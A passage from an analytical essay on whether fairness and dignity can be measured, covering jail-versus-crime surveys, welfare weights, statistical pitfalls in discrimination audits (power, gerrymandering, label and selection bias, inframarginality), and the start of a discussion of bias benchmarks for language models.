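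Numbers therefore exist for at least one setting, but the inventory measures distress, and most of its items concern the effects of illness rather than how other people treat the patient. A patient whom the nurses neglect may report few problems if she expects nothing better, while a dying patient may report many even though her care is impeccable. The inventory is useful to clinicians who want to know who needs comfort, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the hospital had wronged anyone.

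Choosing the items also requires a judgment about what dignity is. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018) that such judgments don't disqualify the result as science, though some people think they do. She calls a claim "mixed" if it states an empirical relationship but the definition of one variable presupposes a value judgment. "Unemployment lowers well-being" is mixed, and so is "automated refusals damage claimants' dignity". She thinks researchers should keep such claims, state the value judgments openly and let the people affected contest them. Jacobs and Wallach similarly object that the mathematics of the COMPAS dispute made its value judgments harder for defendants to contest.

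Alexandrova's argument supports measuring dignity on its own scale. Putting it on the same scale as money is a further step, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call commensuration. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), they argue that turning different qualities into amounts of one thing makes complicated choices manageable, partly by throwing information away. They also discuss people who refuse to do this, such as the Yavapai of Fort McDowell, Arizona, whose land a proposed dam would have flooded. The Yavapai objected to planners weighing the land against other benefits because they thought that treating it as something with a price already misdescribed it. Such refusals are evidence for incommensurability, but people also refuse to name a price as a bargaining tactic, so the evidence is stronger if they keep refusing when the offer rises.

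### Pricing a month in jail

Liberty seems about as hard to quantify as dignity. US courts may detain a defendant before trial when the government's interest in safety outweighs her interest in liberty, but the law doesn't specify how to weigh them. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson took this test literally and tried to estimate how large a gain in safety would justify a given loss of liberty.

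Stevenson describes the procedure in the UVA Law podcast episode *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Respondents to an online survey listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a victim of crime. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and being burgled. Anyone who chose jail then chose again, with a longer stay, such as a year. After a few choices, respondents stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. The survey repeated the exercise for robbery and serious assault. Respondents always imagined both harms happening to themselves, because Stevenson and Mayson feared that a question about sending "George" to jail would lead people to assume George had done something bad and discount his suffering.

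*Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, by Stevenson and Mayson in The Appeal, reports a survey in which the median respondent equated a burglary with one day in jail, a robbery with three days, and a serious assault with a month. The answers were similar across race, gender and class. Nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been in jail, and this group's medians almost matched the overall ones.

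These figures can turn a risk score into a comparison of harms. In a validation study of COMPAS, defendants in the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such offence. If the offence does as much harm as a month in jail, detention does 40 times as much harm as it prevents.

Rearrest is an imperfect proxy for offending, but even if only one violent offence in ten led to an arrest, the offending rate would be 25%, and the court would still impose four months of jail to avert the equivalent of one. Graver crimes are a bigger problem for the calculation, because the survey put no value on rape or murder, and a few of those among the averted offences could change the ratio considerably.

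Stevenson and Mayson discuss other limits in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, which they wrote with Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth. The method counts only direct harm to the person, not harm to families and neighbourhoods, and people may be bad at imagining jail. Bambauer and Roth, who had independently used the same method to study sentencing, found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. *Choosing Freedom* also equates a robbery with one day in jail instead of three. Extrapolating from these figures is even riskier. Stevenson says in the podcast that a month in jail would have to avert 30 burglaries, which assumes that 30 days are 30 times as bad as one. That assumption may not hold for someone who would lose her job on the fourth day.

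The survey is moderate evidence that liberty and safety can be measured on the same scale. Stevenson says people were comfortable comparing the two harms directly, and the median answers rise with the seriousness of the crime, as expected. But people who are forced to choose will give an answer even if they think the comparison makes no sense, and group medians can agree even when individuals answer erratically. Asking the same people again a month later would be a better test.

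A more basic limit is that the survey measures only how bad people think jail would be to experience. A woman who would rather spend a month in jail than suffer an assault is comparing two harms to herself. She hasn't agreed that the state may jail her to spare somebody else an assault, least of all if she would have harmed nobody. If the state wrongs her by locking her up for a crime she has not committed, the survey doesn't measure that wrong. Stevenson and Mayson's argument doesn't require measuring it, because they take the cost-benefit test from existing law without endorsing it and argue that most detention fails even that test.

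Narayanan welcomes Stevenson and Mayson's survey as a way of comparing values that seem incommensurable. But he also draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that nobody can usefully rank values in the abstract. How much safety a person would give up for liberty depends on how much of each is at stake, and she may discover her preference only by choosing between particular policies. That is a reason to ask people to compare a month in jail with a particular crime, as the survey did, and to distrust any general exchange rate between dignity and money.

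### Power as weights on people's welfare

Economists often decide how much weight to give each person's welfare and then work out the best policy. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reverse the calculation. They start from the decisions an organisation actually makes and ask what weights would make those decisions the best ones. They propose these implied weights as one measure of people's social power.

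Let *c* be the cost of giving someone a benefit such as training, and *b*(*x*) the average gain to people with recorded characteristics *x*. Suppose the gain is positive and the organisation maximises weighted gains minus costs. The weight *ω*(*x*) on these people's welfare must then satisfy:

- *ω*(*x*) > *c*/*b*(*x*) if the organisation trains all of them
- *ω*(*x*) < *c*/*b*(*x*) if it trains none of them
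- *ω*(*x*) = *c*/*b*(*x*) if it chooses among them at random

For example, suppose a job centre spends £600 on each trainee. Training would raise a graduate's income by £1,000 and a single mother's by £3,000, but the centre trains only graduates. This policy makes sense only if a pound gained by a graduate is valued at more than 60p and a pound gained by a single mother at less than 20p. The centre is acting as if graduates' gains matter more than three times as much as single mothers' gains. It may not have intended this. Perhaps the software picks whoever is likely to find work soonest, and graduates find work quickly even without training.

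This is why Kasy and Abebe care about who chooses an algorithm's objective. Fairness is usually measured without questioning the objective. If an employer could predict productivity perfectly and hired purely for profit, its hiring would satisfy predictive parity by definition, however unequal the results. In a simulation with the COMPAS data, Kasy and Abebe found that perfect prediction would also satisfy predictive parity, but Black defendants would spend an average of 23 more days in jail than white defendants. Under a rule that lowered Black defendants' scores and raised white defendants' scores by one point each, the gap was 12 days. The simulation estimated jail time but not welfare weights.

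The formula mostly gives limits on the weights rather than exact values, so the graduates' weight in the example could be 0.7 or 70. It also requires a good estimate of the training's effects. Someone still has to decide what counts as a gain, and if they choose income, dignity is again left out.

Even with perfect data, the weights would show whom a rule favours, not whether anyone is dominated in Pettit's sense. The kindly master may give his slave's welfare a very high weight, but he can still change his mind tomorrow, and the weights would change only after he did. To detect domination, an investigator would do better to record who can change the rule and who can overrule that person, which requires little arithmetic.

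### What numbers do to institutions

Even if researchers overcame these problems and produced a sound dignity score, it might not stay sound. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The number of complaints, for example, may track disrespect quite well until people's bonuses depend on it. Jacobs and Wallach describe how, when American school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test results, schools manipulated their scores and teachers taught to the test.

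A number can also change what people think the problem is, which Narayanan calls performativity. He argues that policymakers take numbers more seriously than other evidence and gradually come to define discrimination as whatever researchers can count. In his experience, US regulators who look at hiring software care mainly about whether it selects fewer Black applicants than white ones. That disparity is easy to remove from a tool that works like a random number generator, so the vendor removes it and keeps selling the tool. Applicants still get no explanation of the result and no way to challenge it.

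In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) worries about how numbers affect people's own goals. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still-developing values enters a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical, versions of them, and the simple versions come to dominate her reasoning. Nguyen describes a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. He argues that we are vulnerable to value capture because clear values are convenient, both for thinking privately and for justifying ourselves to others.

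His 2026 book *The Score* opens with his own experience. As 99% Invisible recounts it, Nguyen came to treat journal rankings as the measure of success in philosophy, became bored with what he was writing, and nearly left the profession. According to a review in Publishers Weekly, he thinks that keeping score encourages creativity in games but leads to rigid policies and distorted values in institutions.

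Value capture would be harder to fix than the problem Goodhart described. A manager who hides the complaints form knows what he is doing, so a measure that is harder to manipulate would restrain him. A manager whose values have been captured believes that an office with a score of 85 treats people well, and a more accurate score might even strengthen that belief. Similarly, a perfectly accurate Fitbit would not have got the couple to the opera. These examples are anecdotes, though, and many people count their steps and still go out to dinner.

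Refusing to measure dignity also has a drawback, because an agency without a dignity score will probably go on managing what it does measure, such as spending and processing times. Narayanan doesn't want to abandon quantitative work, partly because that would leave the field to researchers and companies who think less critically about it. A reasonable compromise would be for someone outside the agency to collect the score and use it to decide which offices to investigate, without attaching bonuses or targets to it.

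### Can a harm without a number be refuted?

A sceptic might object that this makes the critics' position unfalsifiable, because they could dismiss any favourable number as partial or corrupting.

Quite a lot of evidence could count against a claim about dignity or power, because evidence doesn't have to be numerical. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. The claim that a welfare agency dominates its claimants would be hard to defend if the law required the agency to give reasons, claimants could afford to appeal a refusal to an independent tribunal, and the agency obeyed rulings against it. An investigator could check all of this by reading the rules and case files and following a few claimants through an appeal.

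Evidence could also refute the complaint about video interviews, which assumes that employers judge applicants without caring whether the judgment is true. Company records might show that managers compared the scores with new employees' later performance and stopped using the tool when the scores proved worthless. Those managers would have cared, so the complaint against them would fail.

Evidence cannot refute the moral premise that it is wrong to hold unaccountable power over people, but it also cannot refute the premise that fairness requires equal false positive rates.

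The sceptic has a point against critics who dismiss each new right of appeal as "not meaningful" without saying what a meaningful one would be. These critics should say in advance what would satisfy them, such as a named official who must explain every stopped payment within two weeks and has the power to restart it.

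## Statistical theory: why a measured gap of zero does not establish fairness

An auditor who wants to call a system fair should say in advance how small a gap must be to ignore, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. If she only tests for a difference and finds no statistically significant one, her evidence of fairness is much weaker.

### Too few people to see a gap

Suppose the software at a welfare agency wrongly rejects 5% of eligible claimants in one group and 10% in another. An auditor who doesn't know this checks 200 eligible claimants from each group. Suppose she finds 10 wrong rejections in the first group and 20 in the second, which is what she would find on average. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.058, which means that if the true rates were equal, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about 6% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result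 statistically significant only when the p-value is below 5%, so she has to report that she found no significant gap, even though her sample matches the true rates exactly.

Other samples would show a wider or narrower gap. Across all possible samples, her chance of getting a significant result, called the statistical power of her audit, is about 48%. To raise it to 80%, a common target, she would need about 435 eligible claimants from each group.

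She would learn more from a confidence interval than from the verdict alone. Say she finds 14 wrong rejections in one group and 16 in the other, or 7% and 8%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap then runs from about −4 to +6 percentage points. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95% of studies.) Her data are consistent with a gap of zero, but also with a system that wrongly rejects six more people per hundred in the second group than in the first.

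She needs an equivalence test to support a claim of equality. This test reverses the usual starting assumption. She sets a limit, such as two percentage points, and assumes that the true gap is at least that large in either direction. She can reject this assumption only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. Hers runs from about −3 to +5, so her data fail the test. Even if she had found no gap, she would have needed about 940 people per group to pass. She would need about 3,000 per group to have an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero.

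Someone has to decide how large a gap is tolerable, because statistics can't determine that limit. A gap of two percentage points means 2,000 extra wrong rejections for every 100,000 eligible claimants.

An audit that finds no errors can be especially misleading. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, known as the "rule of three". With no errors among 200 people, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, and with none among 50, it could be nearly 6%. An auditor who checked 200 people from a majority group and 50 from a minority could report a gap of zero while knowing very little about the minority's error rate. This matters for tests of police facial recognition, in which errors are often few.

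### Small biases that compound

A bias too small for an ordinary audit to detect can still matter a great deal if the same people encounter it repeatedly. Narayanan gives the example of Fortune 500 companies, where about 1% of chief executives are Black, compared with about 7% of the workforce. He imagines that managers rate a white employee 2.5% higher than an equally good Black colleague in every quarterly review. If reaching the top takes 20 years, or 80 reviews, the bias compounds to a factor of about 7.2 (1.025^80), which could account for the whole sevenfold difference.

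The model makes the strong assumptions that the bias always has the same size and direction, that nobody corrects it, and that each advantage multiplies the previous ones. These assumptions would fit a career with 80 hurdles, where white employees are 2.5% more likely to clear each one. If the advantages added together instead of multiplying, the ratio would be 3, and if a promotion committee averaged the reviews, the white employee would finish only 2.5% ahead. So the model shows only that small biases could have produced the disparity.

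Narayanan estimates that detecting such a bias would take tens of thousands of reviews, which seems about right. If ratings typically vary by 30% of their average and 7% of reviews concern Black employees, detecting it with 80% power requires about 17,000 independent reviews. He concludes that this kind of discrimination is practically invisible to quantitative methods. That is true for most outsiders, but it overstates the difficulty for the companies, since a large employer may produce that many reviews in a year. The employer would have more trouble showing that the employees had performed equally well, because the reviews may be its only record of performance.

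Narayanan also blames the habit of studying "snapshots", meaning data from one system at one time. Someone whose credit record affects her loan, flat and insurance may face a slight bias in each decision, yet separate audits of the three companies could all find no disparity.

### Subgroups that cancel out

Larger samples don't help when opposite biases cancel. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a system that accepts only Black men and white women. With 100 people in each subgroup, the results are:

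| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Rate by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Rate by sex | 50% | 50% | |

A system can reject every Black woman and every white man, yet show no gap to an auditor who compares only races or only sexes. This is called fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party, but it can happen without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common methods for making systems fair often equalised rates for single groups but left substantial gaps between combinations of groups.

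Auditors can check combinations of characteristics, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 people would contain fewer than ten people per combination on average. Running many tests also produces false alarms. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a system with no gaps has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference.

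No imperfect system can be fair to every conceivable subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, it is unfair to the group consisting of everyone it misclassified. They therefore limit the search to subgroups defined by simple rules, and weight each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. The weighting makes the estimates more reliable, but it also treats a 50-point gap affecting 1% of people the same as a one-point gap affecting half of them.

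Kearns and colleagues also proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a well-known learning problem that probably no fast method can solve in every case. Ordinary learning algorithms often do well enough in practice, and the team used them to search for gaps across 18 protected characteristics in a data set on crime in American communities.

### Biased records of what happened

Biased arrests can make a tool like COMPAS look better than it is, and they can also hide a gap between groups entirely. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls such errors in the recorded outcome "label bias."

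Suppose courts want to predict serious offending but judge a tool by arrests. The following figures are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested for a serious offence | 200 | 200 |
| Arrested only for minor conduct | 0 | 100 |
| Never arrested | 800 | 700 |
| Never arrested, but flagged | 80 | 70 |
| Flagged and arrested only for minor conduct | 0 | 100 |

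Assuming that police caught everyone who committed a serious offence, 800 people in each group committed none. The tool flagged 80 of them in group A and 170 in group B, so the true false positive rates are 10% and 21%. An auditor who treats every arrest as reoffending divides 80 by 800 and 70 by 700, and gets 10% for both groups. A larger sample would make her more confident in these rates without correcting the error.

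Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution. Many practitioners look only at arrests for violent crime, which they believe depend less on police discretion. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and it can't help in settings such as health care, where medical spending may be used as a proxy for medical need.

### People missing from the data

Discrimination can also determine who appears in the data. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) studies this problem in police records, which cover the people officers stop but not those they see and leave alone.

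Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians who behave in the same ways. They stop 100 white pedestrians, all for violent crimes, and use force on 20 of them. They stop 100 Black pedestrians for violent crimes and another 200 for no good reason, and use force on 60 of the 300. In the stop records, force occurs in 20% of stops for both races. But of the 1,000 pedestrians of each race whom the officers saw, they used force on 20 white people and 60 Black people.

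Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, give a formula for the correction:

true risk ratio = risk ratio in the records × (odds that a stopped person is Black ÷ odds that a person seen by police is Black)

In the example, the ratio in the records is 1. Black pedestrians make up 300 of the 400 people stopped, which is odds of 3, and half of the people seen, which is odds of 1. The true ratio is therefore 1 × 3 / 1 = 3. Zhao and colleagues applied this method to New York's stop-and-frisk records and concluded that ignoring selection may understate the effect of race on police violence by a factor of ten or more. The weak point is the odds among people seen. Nobody records the people officers see but do not stop, so Zhao and colleagues used general surveys as a substitute. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of using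 population figures this way, since police often stop people who live elsewhere.

Knox and colleagues instead calculated the range of bias consistent with the stop records. They assumed that all uses of force appear in the records, that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass, and that force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make regardless of race as in discretionary ones. They also needed an outside estimate of what share of stops of minority civilians were discriminatory, and put it at about a third.

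In a post about the article, Knox and colleagues describe a null result that this correction overturned. The usual method estimated that New York officers handcuffed Hispanic civilians because of their ethnicity 0.4 times per 1,000 encounters, which was not significantly different from zero. The corrected estimate was at least 13 per 1,000. *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) later reported a coding error that slightly changed the estimates for Black civilians but none of the conclusions.

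Some research on selected records is still useful. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue that the timing of decisions matters. Suppose a prosecutor reads police reports about people under arrest and decides whom to charge. The arrests may have been discriminatory, but they happened before the prosecutor learned anyone's race. If researchers can see everything relevant that the prosecutor saw, and can find comparable cases of both races, they can estimate whether race affected the charging decision. Gaebler and colleagues applied this approach to about 20,000 felony arrests in a large American county.

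The two teams disagree less than they appear to, because they examine different decisions. Gaebler and colleagues concede that police use of force remains difficult to study, since the same officer usually decides whom to stop and whether to use force. They also accept that a police report may itself be discriminatory. If officers described Black suspects' conduct in harsher terms, a study of a prosecutor who treated identical reports identically would still correctly find no discrimination by the prosecutor, but it would not show that the police had been fair.

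Selection into the data can even reverse a measured gap. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) found a disparity against the majority in New Orleans police data, but traced it to emergency calls that were probably biased against the minority. Needless calls about minority residents could add people to the records whom officers have no reason to act against, which would lower the minority's measured rate of police action.

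A similar change in the denominator can make a risk tool look fairer. Say courts detain 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 25%. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors starting to pursue minor drug cases that mostly involve Black people. If this adds 100 low-risk Black defendants, none of whom would reoffend, and judges release them all, the rate falls to 20%. If the white rate was already 20%, prosecuting more Black people has closed the gap.

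### Controlling for too much

Researchers often control for a variable, meaning that they compare only people who are alike in that respect. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a well-known case, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

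Suppose physics admits 60% of applicants and English 20%, whatever their sex. Of 100 men, 80 apply to physics and 20 to English; of 100 women, 20 apply to physics and 80 to English. The university admits 52 men and 28 women, though neither department has a gap.

Whether this clears the university depends on why the departments differ. If physics has more places than good applicants, the comparison within departments seems reasonable. If the university gives English few places because it thinks less of subjects that women choose, controlling for department removes the discrimination from the analysis.

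The Duke Power Company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. A statistician who compared only employees with the same schooling could have found no racial gap in promotions. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that the diploma requirement was illegal because it had little to do with job performance.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to researchers' usual definition of discrimination as the difference race makes when everything else about a person stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this definition reduces race to its outward signs, such as skin colour or a name. If race is a social status, created through slavery, segregation and unequal access to jobs and housing, then much of what researchers hold constant is part of what race is. Hu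 and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to isolating the effect of being Catholic while controlling for belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but nobody could explain what Catholicism is without referring to such beliefs and practices.

Even an experiment can miss discrimination based on factors it holds constant. Narayanan describes a study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Because the paired résumés gave equivalent addresses, the comparison couldn't detect discrimination against people from Black neighbourhoods. An employer who rejected applicants only because of where they lived would have shown no gap.

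Dropping all controls would be no better, because a bank that looks only at income would then be indistinguishable from one that rejects Black applicants outright. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) object to researchers choosing controls without saying what they think race is and which differences they think justify unequal treatment. They don't object to empirical tests of discrimination themselves. A researcher who controls for defendants' criminal records, for instance, has assumed that courts may fairly treat people with different records differently, which is a moral premise that may be right but that the regression can't test.

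So researchers should report the gap both with and without each contested control. If a gap disappears only after controlling for diplomas, readers know that they need to debate whether that control is appropriate. The same kind of question arises in a disputed study of Uber drivers' pay.

### Different standards behind equal rates

Many people would call a decision-maker fair if she held everyone to the same standard, for example by detaining defendants only when their risk of reoffending exceeds a fixed threshold. Fairness metrics average over everyone on either side of that threshold, including people whose cases were never close, so they do not measure the threshold itself. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

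In the following invented example, a court knows every defendant's true risk and handles 200 people from each group:

| Risk of reoffending | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 detained | none |
| 50% | none | 100 detained |
| 30% | 50 detained | 20 released |
| 10% | 100 released | none |
| 5% | none | 80 released |

The court detains half of each group. In each group, 60 people would reoffend if released, and the court detains 50 of them. It also detains 50 of the 140 who would not reoffend, so both groups have a false positive rate of 36%, and half of the detained people in both would have reoffended. The gap is therefore zero on every metric based on the counts of correct and incorrect decisions. Yet the court detains people with a 30% risk if they belong to group A and releases them if they belong to group B.

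Calibration can also hide unequal standards. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode. If Black and white residents of each area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. But if Black applicants mostly live in areas with high default rates, the bank can use the scores to refuse nearly all of them, including many whose income and credit history would have shown them to be good risks. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

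A single score threshold can hold two groups to different standards. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would apply a stricter standard to women, even without considering sex.

Poorer information can also close a gap. Using the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually made the risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The original estimates had a 76% chance of ranking a random Black reoffender above a random Black non-reoffender. The false positive rates of the two races became equal only when that chance had fallen to 57%, not much better than a coin toss. At that point, luck more than risk determined which Black defendants were detained.

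To detect unequal standards, an auditor has to compare people near the threshold, which requires good estimates of individual risk. Label bias makes those estimates hard to obtain, so even this comparison may fail to detect unequal standards.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

Auditors often don't know people's race and have to guess it from names, addresses or photographs. Wrong guesses mix the groups. Suppose the true error rates are 5% and 10%, the groups are equally large, and the auditor misclassifies 20% of each. The measured rates are then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6% and 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 9%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. With 200 people in each group, the auditor's chance of finding a statistically significant gap falls from about 48% to about 21%.

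If a share *m* of each group is misclassified as the other, the measured gap is (1 − 2*m*) times the true one. At 50%, guesses of group membership are no better than chance, and the expected measured gap is zero.

This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to how the system treats people. If a hiring tool penalises Black-sounding names and the auditor guesses race from the same names, she may find a larger gap than she would with accurate data, because she has sorted people by the feature the tool penalises.

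Courts take such problems seriously. Kohler-Hausmann recounts a 2015 case in which the US Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Hispanic drivers. Its expert had two observers count drivers who broke traffic laws and note which looked Hispanic. The judge excluded the study because the observers had no objective standard for deciding who looked Hispanic, and ruled that the department had not proved discrimination. Misclassification could have biased the study's result in either direction, because the expert used the observers' counts as the benchmark for the sheriff's record. But once the judge excluded the study, the uncertainty counted against the department.

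### Who has to prove what

A null hypothesis is what researchers assume until the data give them reason to reject it. In studies of discrimination, the null hypothesis is nearly always that there is no discrimination. Narayanan argues that this choice determines who carries the burden of proof, and that science doesn't dictate it. When new variants of Covid-19 appeared, some scientists said there was no evidence that vaccines worked against the variants, while others said there was no evidence that vaccines worked less well. Both statements were true, but they suggested opposite advice.

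Given how much evidence of racism exists elsewhere, Narayanan thinks researchers could reasonably start by assuming that discrimination caused a disparity as stark as the one among chief executives. Anyone who denied this would then have the burden of proof.

Reversing the burden of proof can make equal systems fail, and how many fail depends heavily on sample size. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 systems, 100 have error rates of 5% for one group and 10% for another, and the other 900 have no gap. Auditors check 200 people per group. If they test the usual null hypothesis of no gap, they catch about 48 of the 100 unequal systems and wrongly flag about 45 of the 900 equal ones. If every company instead has to show that its gap is below two percentage points, no system can pass with so little data, not even the 900 equal ones. With 3,000 people per group, about 720 of the 900 would pass, and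 almost none of the unequal ones would.

A reversed burden of proof works badly where data are scarce. A small employer, for example, may never have 3,000 applicants from any group. It works much better where the company can collect more data, which is an argument for placing it on large companies, since they control the data and otherwise benefit from not looking for disparities.

Narayanan's proposal goes beyond this arithmetic because it presumes the cause of a gap as well as its existence. An employer might be held responsible for a gap caused by its applicants' unequal schooling. It might also respond by hiring carelessly from one group to equalise the numbers, which would not help anyone for long.

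American employment law divides the burden of proof between employee and employer. In Narayanan's summary, an employee first presents evidence such as a disparity, without having to prove what caused it. The employer must then show that a business necessity explains the disparity. If the employer succeeds, the employee can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would have served the same purpose. Narayanan admires this as a way of deciding with incomplete evidence, though he thinks the law has many other limitations.

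This process seems a better model for research than a fixed presumption in either direction, because each side has to produce the evidence it is best placed to find. But when a claimant relies on statistics, the process starts with a measured disparity. If opposite disparities in subgroups cancel out, or biased records hide the gap, the employer may never have to explain anything.

### What a null result and a gap can establish

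A null result from a large, careful audit is still valuable. If an auditor checks 10,000 eligible claimants from each of two groups and finds that the agency wrongly rejected 7.5% of both, the 95% confidence interval for the gap extends about 0.7 percentage points either side of zero. Provided that the eligibility records are sound and the sample represents the people whom the system affects, she has shown that the agency doesn't wrongly reject one group much more often than the other. The agency can fairly cite her result if it is accused of doing so, but not in response to a complaint about Black women in particular or about people whom officials discouraged from applying.

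A measured gap also doesn't prove unfairness. Chance alone produces a significant gap in about one in twenty tests of equal groups, and biased records or selection can create a gap as easily as they can hide one. Even with perfect data, groups held to the same standard can have different error rates because their distributions of risk differ, a problem called inframarginality. Suppose a court detains everyone whose true risk exceeds 50%. Group A has 100 people with a 60% risk and 100 with a 10% risk, while group B has 50 people with a 60% risk and 150 with a 10% risk. The false positive rate is 40 out of 130 (31%) in group A and 20 out of 155 (13%) in group B.

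Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that differences in error rates often reflect how risk varies within groups more than the quality of decisions. In Broward County, police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. With a common detention threshold of 25% risk, Black defendants would have the higher false positive rate. The optimal thresholds for equalising the rates would be 17% for one race and 31% for the other. (The paper assigns the 31% to white defendants, but its explanation that they would face too strict a standard makes sense only if their threshold is 17%.) Courts would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

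This is a strong argument against treating any gap in error rates as proof of bias. It is weaker as a defence of a particular tool, because it assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that a mistaken detention harms everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that both assumptions can fail. They also accept that past discrimination helped create the differences in reoffending, but they think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying those differences accurately.

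Narayanan rejects separating discrimination from inequality because he sees discrimination as the way inequality perpetuates itself. On his view, a court that jails more Black people because of risks that earlier injustice created continues that injustice, even if its risk estimates are accurate. Better data could show whether the court applies the same standard to everyone, but not whether that is enough to make its decisions fair.

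## Controlled tests on models: what a bias benchmark can miss

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are easier to test for bias than courts or police forces. A researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times and change only a name, so there is less risk of error from small samples, people missing from the records, or guesses about who belongs to which group. But the results depend on which questions the researcher chooses, and a model that shows no gap between groups on one set can show a large gap on another.

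### How the tests work

The simplest method uses matched prompts, which are identical except for a name or a group label. It copies Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious résumés. If a model recommends interviewing "Emily" more often than "Lakisha" given the same résumé, the name must be the reason, because nothing else differs.

Stereotype question sets work more like an exam. In the best known, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them uses drugs, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is that nobody can know. For these ambiguous questions, BBQ's creators, Alicia Parrish and colleagues, combine how often the model is wrong with how far its wrong answers lean towards the stereotype:

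score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of answers naming a person that fit the stereotype − 1)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A model that gives the right answer 98% of the time can't score above 0.02, even if all its mistakes follow the stereotype.

Whoever runs a bias benchmark must also choose how to lay out the questions. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) counts ten interchangeable ways to display the answer options and argues that choosing one over another is arbitrary. Its own tests omit the options and have the model give its reasons before it answers.

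Treating groups equally is sometimes wrong. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses 1,819 questions from the Difference Awareness benchmark, each about Black and white people or about women and men. In 1,121 of them, the correct answer distinguishes between the groups, for example because the law does. A model that always treated the groups alike would get 62% of the questions wrong.

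Association tests give a model a list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and have it write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. No single pairing is wrong, so researchers look for a pattern. Stories and other open-ended answers have no options to count, so researchers use a grader, often another language model, to judge whether two answers differ in a stereotypical way.

### Models that pass one test and fail another

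*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 appeared almost unbiased on standard tests. The model correctly answered 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, wrote about different groups in a similar tone, and treated people nearly alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

Bai and colleagues then ran two less direct tests on eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, and four open models based on Meta's Llama (Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat). Their 33,600 prompts covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

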